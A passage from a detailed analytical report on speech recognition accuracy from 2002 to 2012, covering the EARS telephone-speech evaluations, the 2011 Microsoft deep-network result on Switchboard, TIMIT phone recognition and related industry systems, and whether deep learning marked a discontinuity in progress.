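| Training data, 360 to 2,100 hours | IBM | 30.2% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Training data, 370 to 2,300 hours | BBN | 24.6% | 21.5% | 13% |
| Discriminative training | Cambridge | 33.3% | 30.1% | 10% |
| Adapting to the speaker's vocal tract | Cambridge | 42.1% | 38.0% | 10% |
| Adapting the bell curves to the speaker | Cambridge | 30.1% | 27.5% | 9% |
| Discriminatively trained features | IBM | 20.6% | 19.2% | 7% |
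| Combining six systems | Cambridge | 25.7% | 24.2% | 6% |

The extra data came mainly from the Fisher collection, for which EARS paid volunteers a small sum to talk to strangers by phone. Training data grew from 360 to 2,100 hours, about a sixfold increase, though Chen and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude. About half of IBM's gain from the extra data came through the language model and half through the scoring of sounds.

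Ordinary training fits each bell curve to the frames that belong to its own state. Discriminative training also uses wrong transcripts that the recogniser scores highly, and adjusts the curves to make those transcripts less likely relative to the correct one. IBM extended the idea to the features, the lists of numbers that describe each frame. Its method, fMPE, learns a correction to those numbers and applies it before the Gaussian mixtures score them. Chen and colleagues considered fMPE their most important advance.

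Speaker adaptation adjusts the recogniser to the person on the line. One method stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to compensate for the length of the speaker's vocal tract. In another, the recogniser makes a rough transcript of the call, uses it to shift the bell curves towards how that speaker produces each sound, and then transcribes the call again.

Combining recognisers reduces errors because different systems make different mistakes. Cambridge ran six versions of its 2002 system, lined up their candidate words and chose the word with the most support at each point. The whole process took about 320 times as long as the recording. BBN and LIMSI also adapted each lab's models to the other lab's transcript. On one set of development calls, the error rate fell from 18.0% after BBN's first pass to 15.5% after LIMSI's, and to 13.4% after several more rounds of adapting and combining.

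IBM attributed about half of its improvement over the best 2003 system to the extra data and half to better methods. For BBN's part of the joint system, the extra data accounted for 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained. A lab can't get six times as much data every year, which is a reason not to project the pace of 2004 forward.

The returns to data also shrink. In earlier Cambridge experiments, trebling the training data from 20 hours lowered the error rate by more than four points, and trebling it again lowered it by only 1.6. (The larger sets also included calls more like the test calls, so the comparison isn't clean.)

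### Neural networks in the older systems

Some of the systems behind this trend already used neural networks. The 2004 BBN/LIMSI system had a neural language model, which LIMSI trained on 27 million words of call transcripts. It lowered the error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 points compared with LIMSI's count-based model alone.

Neural networks still supplied features to some Gaussian-mixture systems, as they had since the 1990s. Chen and colleagues called such methods "increasingly successful" and cited a 2005 paper on using such features in the conversational speech recogniser of SRI, a Californian research institute. They noted that fMPE serves a similar purpose, since both methods transform the input before it reaches the mixtures.

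IBM's 2004 system, however, beat the BBN/LIMSI system on the 2004 test without neural networks, with a word error rate of 15.2% against 16.0%. It used Gaussian mixtures and count-based language models. The trend up to 2004 therefore fairly represents what the older methods could do, even if neural networks improved some systems by a few tenths of a point.

### Did accuracy stop improving, or did the tests stop?

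EARS ended after the 2004 evaluation, although its targets ran to 2007. DARPA had said the programme would continue only if it met its targets, but the BBN/LIMSI system beat the 2004 telephone target by two points, so poor results on telephone speech probably weren't the reason it ended. Woodland called the later targets "extremely challenging" and pointed out that human transcribers disagree about some words, which keeps the measured error rate above zero even for a perfect recogniser.

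In 2005 DARPA began funding a different programme, GALE, which concentrated on recognising Mandarin and Arabic and translating them into English. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists October 2004 as the last evaluation with English telephone conversations. The evaluations of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered English meetings instead. Meetings are harder to transcribe when the microphones are far from the speakers. The best error rate with several distant microphones in 2005 was 30.0%, according to Fiscus, Radde and colleagues in *The Rich Transcription 2005 Spring Meeting Recognition Evaluation*.

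In May 2009 NIST collected its results in a chart, which Harper reproduced in *Babel*, a presentation for IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. The horizontal axis covers 1988 to 2011. The vertical axis shows the error rate from 1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale, so a steady relative reduction appears as a straight line. The chart has separate lines for different kinds of speech, including read sentences, air-travel enquiries and broadcast news. Telephone calls have several lines, including Switchboard, Switchboard II, Switchboard Cellular and Fisher. A band from 2% to 4% marks the range of human error.

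The error rate on English telephone speech was falling fast in the last tests NIST ran. The chart can look like a plateau because whenever NIST moved to harder calls, a new line started at a higher error rate, which hid some of the progress on the old ones. The English telephone lines also end well above the human band, and the next several years are empty because NIST ran no English telephone tests.

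Progress on telephone speech probably slowed between 2005 and 2010, but without a common test nobody can say by how much. In 2008, Gales and Young still saw steady progress in the field as a whole. But Saon and coauthors, several of whose IBM colleagues had built the 2004 system, looked back on 2004 as the "height of technological development" for Gaussian-mixture systems. The labs had also already used the Fisher calls, so the biggest source of the 2004 gains could add little more.

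The gap in testing also leaves the old record on the Switchboard test uncertain. Cambridge's 16.4% from 2002 is the best documented Gaussian-mixture result from the evaluation years, so the record by 2010 was 16.4% or lower. It was probably lower, since the recognisers of 2004 were much better.

IBM's 2004 system made 21% fewer errors than the best 2003 system on the 2003 test. If the best 2003 system was about as good as Cambridge's 2002 system, which had a 16.4% error rate on the Switchboard test, the same reduction would give IBM's system a rate of roughly 13.0% on that test (16.4 × 0.79). This estimate could be off by a point or two in either direction, because gains vary between sets of calls and Cambridge had developed its system on the Switchboard test. But it means that the first hybrid neural result on that test, in 2011, could easily beat its matched baseline without beating the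 best existing Gaussian-mixture systems.

### An obituary for speech recognition

In May 2010, Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas* declared speech recognition dead, arguing that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people manage up to 98% (Fortner, 2010). Fortner wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. Fortner argued that recognisers rely only on how likely words are to occur together, so they get wrong the rare words that carry most of the meaning. Fortner concluded that better speech recognition would require computers to understand what people were saying, and so would have to wait for artificial intelligence.

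The essay found an audience among programmers. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, repeated its figures in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* and added examples of errors by Google's voice search and YouTube's automatic captions. The post also contains a little evidence against the plateau. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to a dictation program, which transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven". When Bliss repeated the test in 2008, after five minutes of training the program on his voice, it got all but two words right.

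Fortner was right that DARPA had moved its money and that NIST had stopped testing telephone conversations. But Fortner dated the last such test to 2002, which leaves out the 2003 and 2004 evaluations, when errors fell fastest. An accuracy of 80%, or roughly a 20% error rate, was a fair summary of the 2002 evaluation, in which Cambridge's overall error rate was 23.9%, but IBM had reached 15.2% on the 2004 test. The claim that more data made no difference is also wrong, since the Fisher calls alone cut errors by about a seventh at both IBM and BBN.

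The speech industry's reply came from Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, which made automated telephone support systems. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Pieraccini called the essay "poorly informed" and argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without its context. Companies could tune a recogniser for a narrow task to over 90% accuracy, and hundreds of thousands of people were using such systems to check flights or manage bank accounts. On funding, Pieraccini wrote that DARPA's attention had shifted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, towards programmes such as GALE.

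Pieraccini mostly defended imperfect recognisers as useful tools. He didn't mention the falling error rates of 2003 and 2004, which would have been a more direct answer. The article ended with the hope that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a "smarter recipe".

Fortner's forecast proved wrong within a few years. Fortner had written that no project in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition, and a year after the essay Microsoft researchers published the first hybrid neural result on the Switchboard test. By 2015 Saon and colleagues had reached a word error rate of 8.0% on that test. The new recognisers didn't need the kind of understanding that Fortner thought necessary. They still learned statistical patterns from recordings and text, and Saon and colleagues listed larger models trained on more data as the first ingredient of a successful system.

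## The 2011 Switchboard result

Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft Research published the first hybrid neural result on the Switchboard test in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011). Deep networks had already done well on voice search, but according to Hinton and colleagues, nobody had trained such a system on more than 48 hours of speech or with thousands of output states. Seide, Li and Yu used 309 hours and 9,304 states. Their system made about a third fewer errors than a Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same recordings.

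Seide, Li and Yu also compared their network with their own best older system, and the network performed only about as well. Accounts of the result usually omit this comparison.

### A third fewer errors from the same recordings

The matched baseline described each frame of sound with 39 numbers and used 40 bell curves for each of the 9,304 states. Each curve has 39 centres, 39 spreads and a weight, so the baseline had 9,304 × 40 × 79, or about 29.4 million, adjustable numbers. Its training included a discriminative stage, which made it more advanced than the most basic version of the old method.

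The network took in 11 frames at once, the one to be scored and five on either side, which makes 429 numbers. They passed through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each to an output layer with one unit per state. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the number of weights is

$$429 \times 2048 + 6 \times 2048^2 + 2048 \times 9304 \approx 45.1 \text{ million}$$

Both systems used the same language model and transcribed each call in a single pass, and neither adapted to the speaker. Seide, Li and Yu tested them on the Switchboard test and on the half of NIST's 2003 test that consists of Fisher calls.

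| System | Training speech | Recognition | Switchboard test | 2003 test, Fisher half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-mixture baseline | 309 hours | One pass, no adaptation | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Hybrid neural system | 309 hours | One pass, no adaptation | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Microsoft's best older system | 2,000 hours | Several passes, adapted to the speaker | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The relative reduction from the first row to the second is 32% on both tests. Differences in scoring could not produce a gap nearly that large, and other researchers found a similar one. Maas, Qi and colleagues at Stanford University trained both kinds of system on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls with different software (*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, 2014). Their Gaussian-mixture system had an error rate of 21.7% on the Switchboard test and their standard-sized network 15.1%,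 a relative reduction of 30%. On the harder CallHome calls, the error rate fell from 36.1% to 27.1%, a relative reduction of 25%.

Leaving out speaker adaptation did favour the network, though. Two years after the original paper, the Microsoft group published results with adaptation for both systems, in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013). Correcting for the length of the speaker's vocal tract and then shifting the features towards each speaker brought the Gaussian-mixture baseline down from 23.6% to 20.4%. The same two steps took a seven-layer network only from 17.1% to 16.4%. The network's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 4.0, and the relative reduction from 28% to 20%. Yu and colleagues explain this by saying that a deep network already learns to ignore many of the differences between speakers, so there is less left for adaptation to fix. (Their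 network lacked two refinements that brought the 2011 error rate down to 16.1%, so 20% is probably a little too low.)

A fair estimate is therefore that deep learning cut errors by between a fifth and a third relative to a matched baseline, depending on how many of the usual techniques the older system uses. Either figure is large for the field. Discriminative training and speaker adaptation, two of the most useful techniques of the previous decade, had each cut errors by around a tenth.

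### Level with the best older systems

The bottom row of the table matters most for the record because it shows Microsoft's best Gaussian-mixture system. That system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker, and combined the results of several recognition passes. Its error rate on the Fisher half of the 2003 test was 18.6%, against 18.5% for the network, a negligible difference. On the Switchboard test the network was a full point better, at 16.1% against 17.1%.

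Other labs had done better than Microsoft years earlier. *CU-HTK Fast System Description* (Evermann, Kim and colleagues, 2003) reports that Cambridge University's entry in the faster category of NIST's 2003 evaluation had an error rate of 18.4% on the Fisher half. So the 2011 network roughly equalled an eight-year-old system that wasn't Cambridge's most elaborate.

IBM's 2004 system was probably much better than either. Its error rate was 16.1% on the whole 2003 test, which is harder than the Fisher half alone. The network's 16.1% on the Switchboard test is an unrelated result that happens to match. The Cambridge fast system scored 22.1% on both halves together, so its error rate on the Fisher half was 83% of its overall rate. Other Cambridge results from 2003 and 2004 give ratios between 80% and 83%. If IBM's errors were split in the same way, its system would have scored about 13% on the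 calls where the network scored 18.5%. The 2011 network did not break the record on the 2003 test or come close to it.

On the Switchboard test, the network lowered the published record for error rate by only 0.3 points, from the 16.4% that Cambridge achieved in 2002. But the better systems of 2004 have no published score on that test. IBM's would probably have scored around 13%, so the network was probably not the most accurate recogniser in existence for those calls.

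Seide, Li and Yu also cited another group's error rate of about 17% for comparison. The figure comes from *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006), which reports 17.5% to 17.8% for several versions of one system. Those scores are for NIST's 2004 test, so they aren't directly comparable with the network's scores on the Switchboard test or the 2003 test. IBM had reached 15.2% on the same 2004 test, so 17% wasn't the record on that test.

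The system that Stolcke and colleagues describe already contained four neural networks, each with about 8 million weights. The networks sorted frames into 46 phone categories, and the Gaussian mixtures used the results as extra features. Adding these features lowered the error rate on the 2004 test from 20.3% to 18.3%, a relative reduction of 10%. Microsoft's 2011 baseline had no such features, so some of the hybrid system's gain over it was already available to Gaussian-mixture systems seven years earlier.

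The baseline also appears to have been weak for its type. *Ongoing Experiments with Fisher Data* (Chan, 2003) reports that a Cambridge Gaussian-mixture system without speaker adaptation scored 22.3% on the same Fisher half of the 2003 test, where Microsoft's baseline scored 27.4%. Both systems used language models that included Fisher transcripts. The Cambridge system may have corrected for vocal-tract length, but that correction lowered the error rate of Microsoft's baseline by only 9% on the Switchboard test, and a 9% cut would bring 27.4% down to about 25%. The network's relative reduction from Cambridge's 22.3% is 17%, about half the headline figure.

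The comparison with Cambridge isn't matched, because the two labs used different recordings and different software. After Cambridge added Fisher recordings to its training data, its unadapted system still scored 20.6%, two points worse than the network.

### What the gap is worth in years

The gap over the matched baseline can be converted into years of earlier progress. The error rates that Saon and colleagues give for 2000 and 2004 imply a pace of about 6% a year. At that rate, going from 23.6% to 16.1% would take

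$$\frac{\ln(23.6/16.1)}{\ln(19.3/15.2)/4} = \frac{0.382}{0.0597} \approx 6.4 \text{ years}$$

The gain from replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network thus matched about six years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. When both systems used speaker adaptation, the change reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 16.4%, which equals 3.7 years of progress at that pace.

The weak point in this calculation is the pace, because the 19.3% for 2000 and the 15.2% for 2004 come from different tests. Other choices of starting pace give quite different answers:

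| Earlier progress used as the yardstick | Reduction per year | 23.6% to 16.1%, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3% (2000) to 15.2% (2004), two different tests | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| 19.3% (2000) to 16.1% (2004), with IBM's score on the 2003 test | 4.4% | 8.4 |
| 19.3% (2000) to about 13.0% (2004), with IBM's estimated score on the Switchboard test | 9.4% | 3.9 |
| Cambridge on the Switchboard test, 2000–2002 | 7.8% | 4.7 |
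| Best systems on the 2003 test, 2003–2004 | 21% | 1.6 |

The third row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison over the full four years, but it depends on a rough estimate. The fourth uses the same test throughout but covers only two years and one lab. The last row has the most reliable numbers, but it covers the least typical year, when the labs had just received six times as much training speech. Six years of progress is a reasonable round figure for the gap, though anything from about four to eight is defensible. At the pace of the fastest year on record, the gap equals less than two years of progress.

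None of these figures is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because they compare two systems built at the same time by the same people, not a new record with an old one. The published record on the Switchboard test fell from a 16.4% error rate in 2002 to 16.1% in 2011. At 6% a year, that is 0.3 years of progress, so the new record came almost nine years late. The length of that delay shouldn't be taken too seriously, since NIST had stopped testing telephone speech and few labs were trying to beat the old score, but the record does rule out a jump ahead of the trend in 2011.

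### Where the gain came from

Seide, Li and Yu built their system up in stages and measured the error rate at each one. Hinton and colleagues reprint the results for both tests:

| System | Switchboard test | 2003 test, Fisher half |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-mixture baseline | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
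| Seven hidden layers instead of one | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Training speech realigned | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| Small weights removed | 16.1% | 18.5% |

With only one hidden layer, the Microsoft group's result would have looked much like those of the 1990s. A one-layer network that saw a single frame at a time was worse than the Gaussian mixtures it replaced. Adding neighbouring frames put it ahead by 1.2 points on the Switchboard test, but ordinary speaker adaptation could improve a Gaussian-mixture system by more than that. When Yu and colleagues adapted both systems to the speaker, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units had a word error rate of 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for the Gaussian mixtures.

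Depth made the biggest difference. The network with one hidden layer had 4,634 units, chosen to give it as many weights as the seven-layer network, about 45.1 million. The drop in error rate from 22.4% to 17.1% therefore came from arranging the same number of weights in more layers. Widening the single layer to about 16,000 units lowered the error rate only to 22.1%. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra layers. With 2,048 units in each layer, the error rate fell from 24.2% with one layer to 20.4% with two, 18.4% with three, 17.2% with five and 17.0% with nine.

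For realignment, the researchers relabeled the training speech with the trained network instead of the Gaussian-mixture system, then trained again on the better labels. In the last stage, they set the smallest weights to zero. This left 15.2 million weights, a third of the original number, and the error rate fell slightly.

On a log scale, depth accounts for 56% of the improvement from 26.0% to 16.1%, and neighbouring frames account for 31%. Realignment and the removal of small weights account for the remaining 13%.

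Every network in the table used the 9,304 states of the Gaussian-mixture system as its outputs, so the table doesn't measure the effect of that choice. These states depend on the neighbouring phones, whereas early hybrid systems used one set of states per phone regardless of its neighbours. Maas and colleagues call the change to context-dependent states critical to the success of the newer hybrid systems.

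Pre-training mattered much less than many people thought at the time. Before the main training, the researchers set the starting weights one layer at a time, by training each layer to model the patterns in its input without being told the correct states. This technique had revived interest in deep networks, so it's an obvious candidate for a sudden breakthrough. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than a percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. Later researchers dropped it. Maas and colleagues started from random weights, and described modern systems as "quite similar" to older neural approaches, with more computing power, more training speech and better optimisation methods. They said modern systems had 10 to 100 times as many weights as the original hybrid systems.

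This makes the 2011 result look more like an old idea that had become practical to compute than a new one. Computing time was already a serious obstacle in 2004. When Stolcke and colleagues planned to train their networks on 2,000 hours of speech, they estimated from smaller experiments that it would take 18 months. They reduced the time by using faster software and training on only part of the data in the early rounds. By 2012, graphics processors had made such training 10 to 100 times faster, according to Hinton and colleagues.

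Gradual growth in computing can still abruptly change which method is best. If networks were improving steadily while Gaussian mixtures had nearly stopped, Gaussian mixtures would hold the record until networks caught up. The record would then start improving faster, but it wouldn't jump. The 2011 scores fit that pattern, since the network was far ahead of a simple Gaussian-mixture system and about level with an elaborate one. They can't confirm it, because only later results could show whether the record began improving faster.

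### The same error rate from a sixth of the data

The 2,000-hour system was trained on more than six times as much speech as the network and took several passes over each call. One can argue that the network broke the trend by matching it with 309 hours and a single pass, and that the record alone doesn't show this because it leaves out how much data and processing each result required.

No plausible amount of extra recorded speech would have taken the simple Gaussian-mixture baseline from an error rate of 23.6% to the network's 16.1%. IBM had cut its error rate from 30.2% to 25.9% by going from 360 to 2,100 hours of speech, a factor of 5.83. If every further increase by that factor had brought the same relative reduction, the baseline would have needed 5.83<sup>2.49</sup>, or about 80, times as much speech to reach 16.1%. That is some 25,000 hours, more than ten times what the labs had.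 BBN's figures give a factor of about 180. These are long extrapolations, and the returns to data were shrinking, so the true factor may have been higher still.

But the comparison with Microsoft's 2,000-hour system exaggerates the saving in data, partly because the one-sixth figure covers only recordings. Both 309-hour systems used a language model trained on the transcripts of all 2,000 hours of Fisher calls, and those transcripts were valuable. In *Experiments with Fisher Data*, Evermann (2004) added Fisher transcripts to the language model of Cambridge's 2003 system and rescored its candidate transcripts. The error rate on the Fisher half of the 2003 test fell from 19.3% to 18.1%, with no change to how the system scored sounds.

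The other reason is that older methods didn't need 2,000 hours to reach that error rate. Cambridge built its fast 2003 system before the big Fisher collection was available for training, when labs had only a few hundred hours of transcribed calls, yet it reached an error rate of 18.4%. The network used no less training data than that system, but it avoided the extra passes and adaptation. The Cambridge system made a rough transcript, refined it in further passes and combined the results, which took about nine times as long as the recording.

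That saving was useful. Early hybrid systems needed 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech on an ordinary processor, and engineers soon cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights less precisely and using faster arithmetic. A simpler system is also easier to build. Saon and colleagues, whose own lab had held the record in 2004, wrote that neural networks had "levelled the playing field", because several groups could now easily beat the old scores with much simpler systems.

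Still, matching an existing error rate with less training data is different from lowering the error rate, and the popular claim is about accuracy. Any lab could also buy the Fisher recordings, so a shortage of speech wasn't what kept the record from improving. The 2011 result would count as a break in accuracy only if the network kept its advantage when it, too, had 2,000 hours of speech and the rest of the older systems' techniques. Both points were in doubt, because speaker adaptation helped the network much less than it had helped Gaussian mixtures, and nobody yet knew how much the network would gain from more data. Switchboard became the standard test for settling these questions, and it stayed in use long enough for the best published error rate to reach 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

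## Phone recognition, voice search, dictation and broadcast news, 2009–2012

The network that cut errors by a third on Switchboard had two predecessors. In 2009, researchers at the University of Toronto developed the basic method on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. Microsoft adapted one of the TIMIT networks to voice search, then applied the voice search method unchanged to Switchboard. Google and IBM tried similar networks on dictation, YouTube videos and news broadcasts. The networks beat the older systems on all of these tasks, but by less than on Switchboard. The TIMIT and broadcast news results can be compared with public scores from earlier years, but the other tasks used the companies' own data.

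### Scores on TIMIT since 1994

TIMIT holds about five hours of speech from 630 Americans. Annotators marked every phone, or individual speech sound, by hand, so researchers can test how well a program recognises phones. The program outputs phones instead of words, and the phone error rate counts substitutions, deletions and insertions, as word error rate does. Most researchers train on the same 3,696 sentences, about three hours of speech. Many report results on the "core test", which has 192 sentences by 24 speakers and lasts only ten minutes.

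Lopes and Perdigão, in *Phone Recognition on the TIMIT Database*, a survey from 2011, list the main results by year, and Hinton and colleagues list them by method. Together they give this series for the core test:

| Year | Method | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recurrent neural network | 26.1% |
| 1998 | Gaussian-mixture system | 25.6% |
| 1998 | Several classifiers combined | 24.4% |
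| 2007 | Hidden trajectory model | 24.8% |
| 2009 | Deep belief network | 23.0% |
| 2010 | Deep belief network, trained on whole sequences of phones | 22.1% |
| 2010 | Deep belief network with a new first layer | 20.5% |
| 2011 | Gaussian-mixture system with large-vocabulary techniques | 21.7% |
| 2012 | Convolutional deep network | 20.0% |

The 1994 result on TIMIT had already come from a neural network. It was a recurrent network, which feeds some of its own output back in as it moves through the recording. The new element in 2009 was depth. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, used a network with four layers of 2,048 units and a narrower fifth layer, pre-trained one layer at a time. The network took in 11 frames and gave a probability to each of 183 states, three for each of TIMIT's 61 phones.

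Its error rate of 23.0% was 1.4 points below the previous best on the core test, a relative reduction of 6%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because 23.0% was the lowest of several scores on that test. The network in the paper's tables that did best on a separate development set scored 23.5% on the core test.

The next improvement was larger, and much of it came from changing the input. Engineers usually transformed the frequency-band energies to remove most of the correlation between them, which suited Gaussian mixtures. A deep network doesn't need this step, and leaving it out lowered the network's error rate from 22.4% to 20.7%. Pre-training had lowered it by only one point, from 23.4%. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010) reached 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* by adding a first layer that models how the inputs vary together.

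### Were the TIMIT results early?

The 2009 result was late. The record fell from 26.1% to 24.4% between 1994 and 1998, or 1.7% a year. At that pace, the step to 23.0% would take

$$\frac{\ln(24.4/23.0)}{\ln(26.1/24.4)/4} = \frac{0.0591}{0.0168} \approx 3.5 \text{ years}$$

Eleven years passed, so by AI Impacts' method the deep belief network came 7.5 years behind the trend.

The 2010 result is harder to judge, because the answer depends on which earlier years set the pace:

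| Earlier progress used as the yardstick | Reduction per year | 23.0% to 20.5%, in years | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 1.7% | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1994–2009 | 0.8% | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| 1998–2009 | 0.5% | 21.4 | 20.4 |

Measured against either of the slower trends, 20.5% counts as a moderate discontinuity. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when the trend is 0.8% a year, a 9% relative reduction is enough to pass the ten-year threshold.

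Progress on the TIMIT core test also seems to have been slow more because researchers neglected it than because older methods had reached their limit. According to Hinton and colleagues, a group at IBM got about the same improvement as the Toronto researchers at about the same time by applying standard large-vocabulary techniques to TIMIT. An IBM Gaussian-mixture system later reached an error rate of 21.7%, better than the deep belief network of 2009. The best network of 2012 made only 8% fewer errors than that system.

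Other researchers had probably beaten 23.0% already. In 2007 a team from Brno University of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology got an error rate of 20.96% on TIMIT's complete test set of 1,344 sentences. Their system fed the outputs of several ordinary neural networks into another one. The complete set seems slightly easier, since the recurrent network of 1994 got 25.0% on it and 26.1% on the core test. By the same ratio, the 2007 system would have got about 21.9% on the core test. If that estimate is right, the 2009 result wasn't a record, and the 2010 result was only about two years early.

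This estimate is open to objection because the Brno recogniser used slightly different phones. It joined the short silence before a "b" or a "t" to the sound that follows, while the standard scoring counts it as silence. For this reason, Mohamed and colleagues leave an earlier Brno result out of their comparison and mention it in a footnote. Nobody seems to have rescored the system with the standard phones, so its place in the series is uncertain.

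A change of slope is easier to defend. The lowest error rate on the core test didn't move for eleven years, then fell from 23.0% to 20.0% between 2009 and 2012, a relative fall of 4.6% a year. Lopes and Perdigão had described the progress of the previous 15 years as "very slight" and thought 80% accuracy would be hard to beat. The convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at neighbouring frequencies, reached 80% a year later. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, now lists an error rate of 10.3% on the core test, so the faster pace lasted if that figure is comparable.

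Progress on TIMIT doesn't always carry over to harder tasks, as Hinton and colleagues warn. Their article therefore also compares the two kinds of system on large-vocabulary speech. The two Switchboard rows of its main table show relative reductions of 32%. These are the others:

| Task | Training speech for the network | Older system, same speech | Hybrid neural system | Older system, more speech | Relative reduction |
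|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft voice search (sentence errors) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 37.1% (2,100 hours) | 16% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | – | 12.3% | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | – | 9% |
| IBM broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% (430 hours) | 7% |

The relative reductions compare systems trained on the same speech, except for Google voice input, where the only older system was trained on more. Two figures are not in the original table: the 37.1% comes from Microsoft's own paper, and the 16.0% for broadcast news comes from a later part of the article. Including the 16.0% changes the comparison for broadcast news.

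### Microsoft's voice search

Microsoft's Bing voice search let people find businesses and places by speaking into a mobile phone, often with music or other voices in the background. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, trained a five-layer network on 24 hours of these requests. They counted a request as wrong if any word was wrong, because the average request had about two words and users mostly repeat the whole request after an error.

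The Gaussian-mixture baseline was well trained for its size. It had 761 states with 24 bell curves each, and discriminative training had lowered its error rate from 39.6% to 36.2%. The network used the same 761 states and reached 30.4%, which is 16% fewer errors than the baseline with discriminative training and 23% fewer than the baseline without it.

An older system trained on 2,100 hours, almost 90 times as much speech, still got 37.1% of requests wrong. This comparison overstates how efficiently the network used data, because the larger system had two handicaps. People had transcribed only 130 of its 2,100 hours. For the rest, Microsoft relied on users confirming the recogniser's output, which gives a correct transcript about 90% of the time. The larger system also lacked discriminative training. If such training had helped it as much as it helped the small one, its error rate would have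 been about 33.9%, and the network would still have made 10% fewer errors.

These experiments also measured the value of using context-dependent states as outputs. On the development set, a three-layer network with one set of states per phone got 64.2% of requests right, worse than the best Gaussian-mixture system at 65.5%. A three-layer network using the Gaussian-mixture system's 761 context-dependent states got 69.6% right, so the network needed the older system's states to beat it.

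With those states, depth mattered less than it did on Switchboard. A network with one hidden layer and no pre-training reached 68.0% accuracy on the development set. Using five layers raised this to 70.3%, and better labels and some tuning raised it to 71.8%. So 2.5 of the 6.3 points gained over the best older system required neither depth nor pre-training. Dahl and colleagues called the single-layer result "perhaps unusually strong" and suggested that voice search requests vary so much in sound that they favour a model with fewer built-in assumptions.

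Training on 24 hours of speech took about four days on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor it would have taken about 30 times as long, or four months.

### Google's voice input and YouTube systems

Google tested the method on far more data. In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues trained one network on 5,870 hours of spoken search queries and dictated messages from Android phones. One pass through the recordings took 321 hours, nearly two weeks.

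Google had trained the older system for this task on a much larger collection of speech, and its error rate was 16.0%. The network reached 12.3%, a relative reduction of 23%. A Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same 5,870 hours as the network would presumably have done worse than 16.0%, so the gap on equal data may be even larger. But the network benefited indirectly from the extra data. Most of its training speech had not been transcribed by hand, so the researchers used the older system's transcripts, keeping those with the highest confidence scores.

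The YouTube comparison is fairer because both systems were trained on the same 1,400 hours of audio, but it shows a smaller gain. The error rate fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, a relative reduction of 9%. Videos can cover any topic, so a language model helps little and the recogniser depends heavily on the sound. One might therefore expect a better way of scoring sounds to help most here.

This is partly because the older YouTube system adapted to each speaker, while the voice input system did not. The YouTube network's hidden layers were also smaller. The YouTube system had 17,552 states, more than twice as many as the voice input system, and a large output layer takes a long time to train. Jaitly and colleagues saved time by using 2,000 units in the lowest hidden layer and 1,000 in each of the others, compared with 2,560 in every layer for voice input. A bigger network might have produced a larger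 gain.

Training the YouTube network on whole sequences instead of separate frames lowered its error rate to 47.1%, and combining its results with those of the older Gaussian mixture system lowered it to 46.2%. For voice input, the same two steps lowered the error rate from 12.3% to 11.8%. The older systems still got some words right that the networks got wrong.

### IBM's broadcast news

IBM had the strongest baseline, a Gaussian-mixture system for English broadcast news that used speaker adaptation and discriminative training of both the features and the Gaussians. The hybrid network took those improved features as input and lowered the error rate from 18.8% to 17.5%.

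Both systems had only 50 hours of training speech. With 430 hours, IBM's Gaussian-mixture system had an error rate of 16.0%, clearly lower than that of the network trained on 50 hours. On Switchboard, by contrast, a network trained on 309 hours matched an older system trained on 2,000.

IBM also used a deep network in another way, to supply features to a Gaussian-mixture system. With 50 hours of speech this worked exactly as well as the hybrid, and Hinton and colleagues give the error rate after each stage of building the system:

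| Stage | 50 hours: ordinary features | 50 hours: network features | Relative reduction | 430 hours: ordinary features | 430 hours: network features | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features adapted to the speaker | 24.8% | 20.6% | 17% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 13% |
| Discriminative training of the features | 20.7% | 19.0% | 8% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 6% |
| Discriminative training of the bell curves | 19.6% | 18.1% | 8% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 4% |
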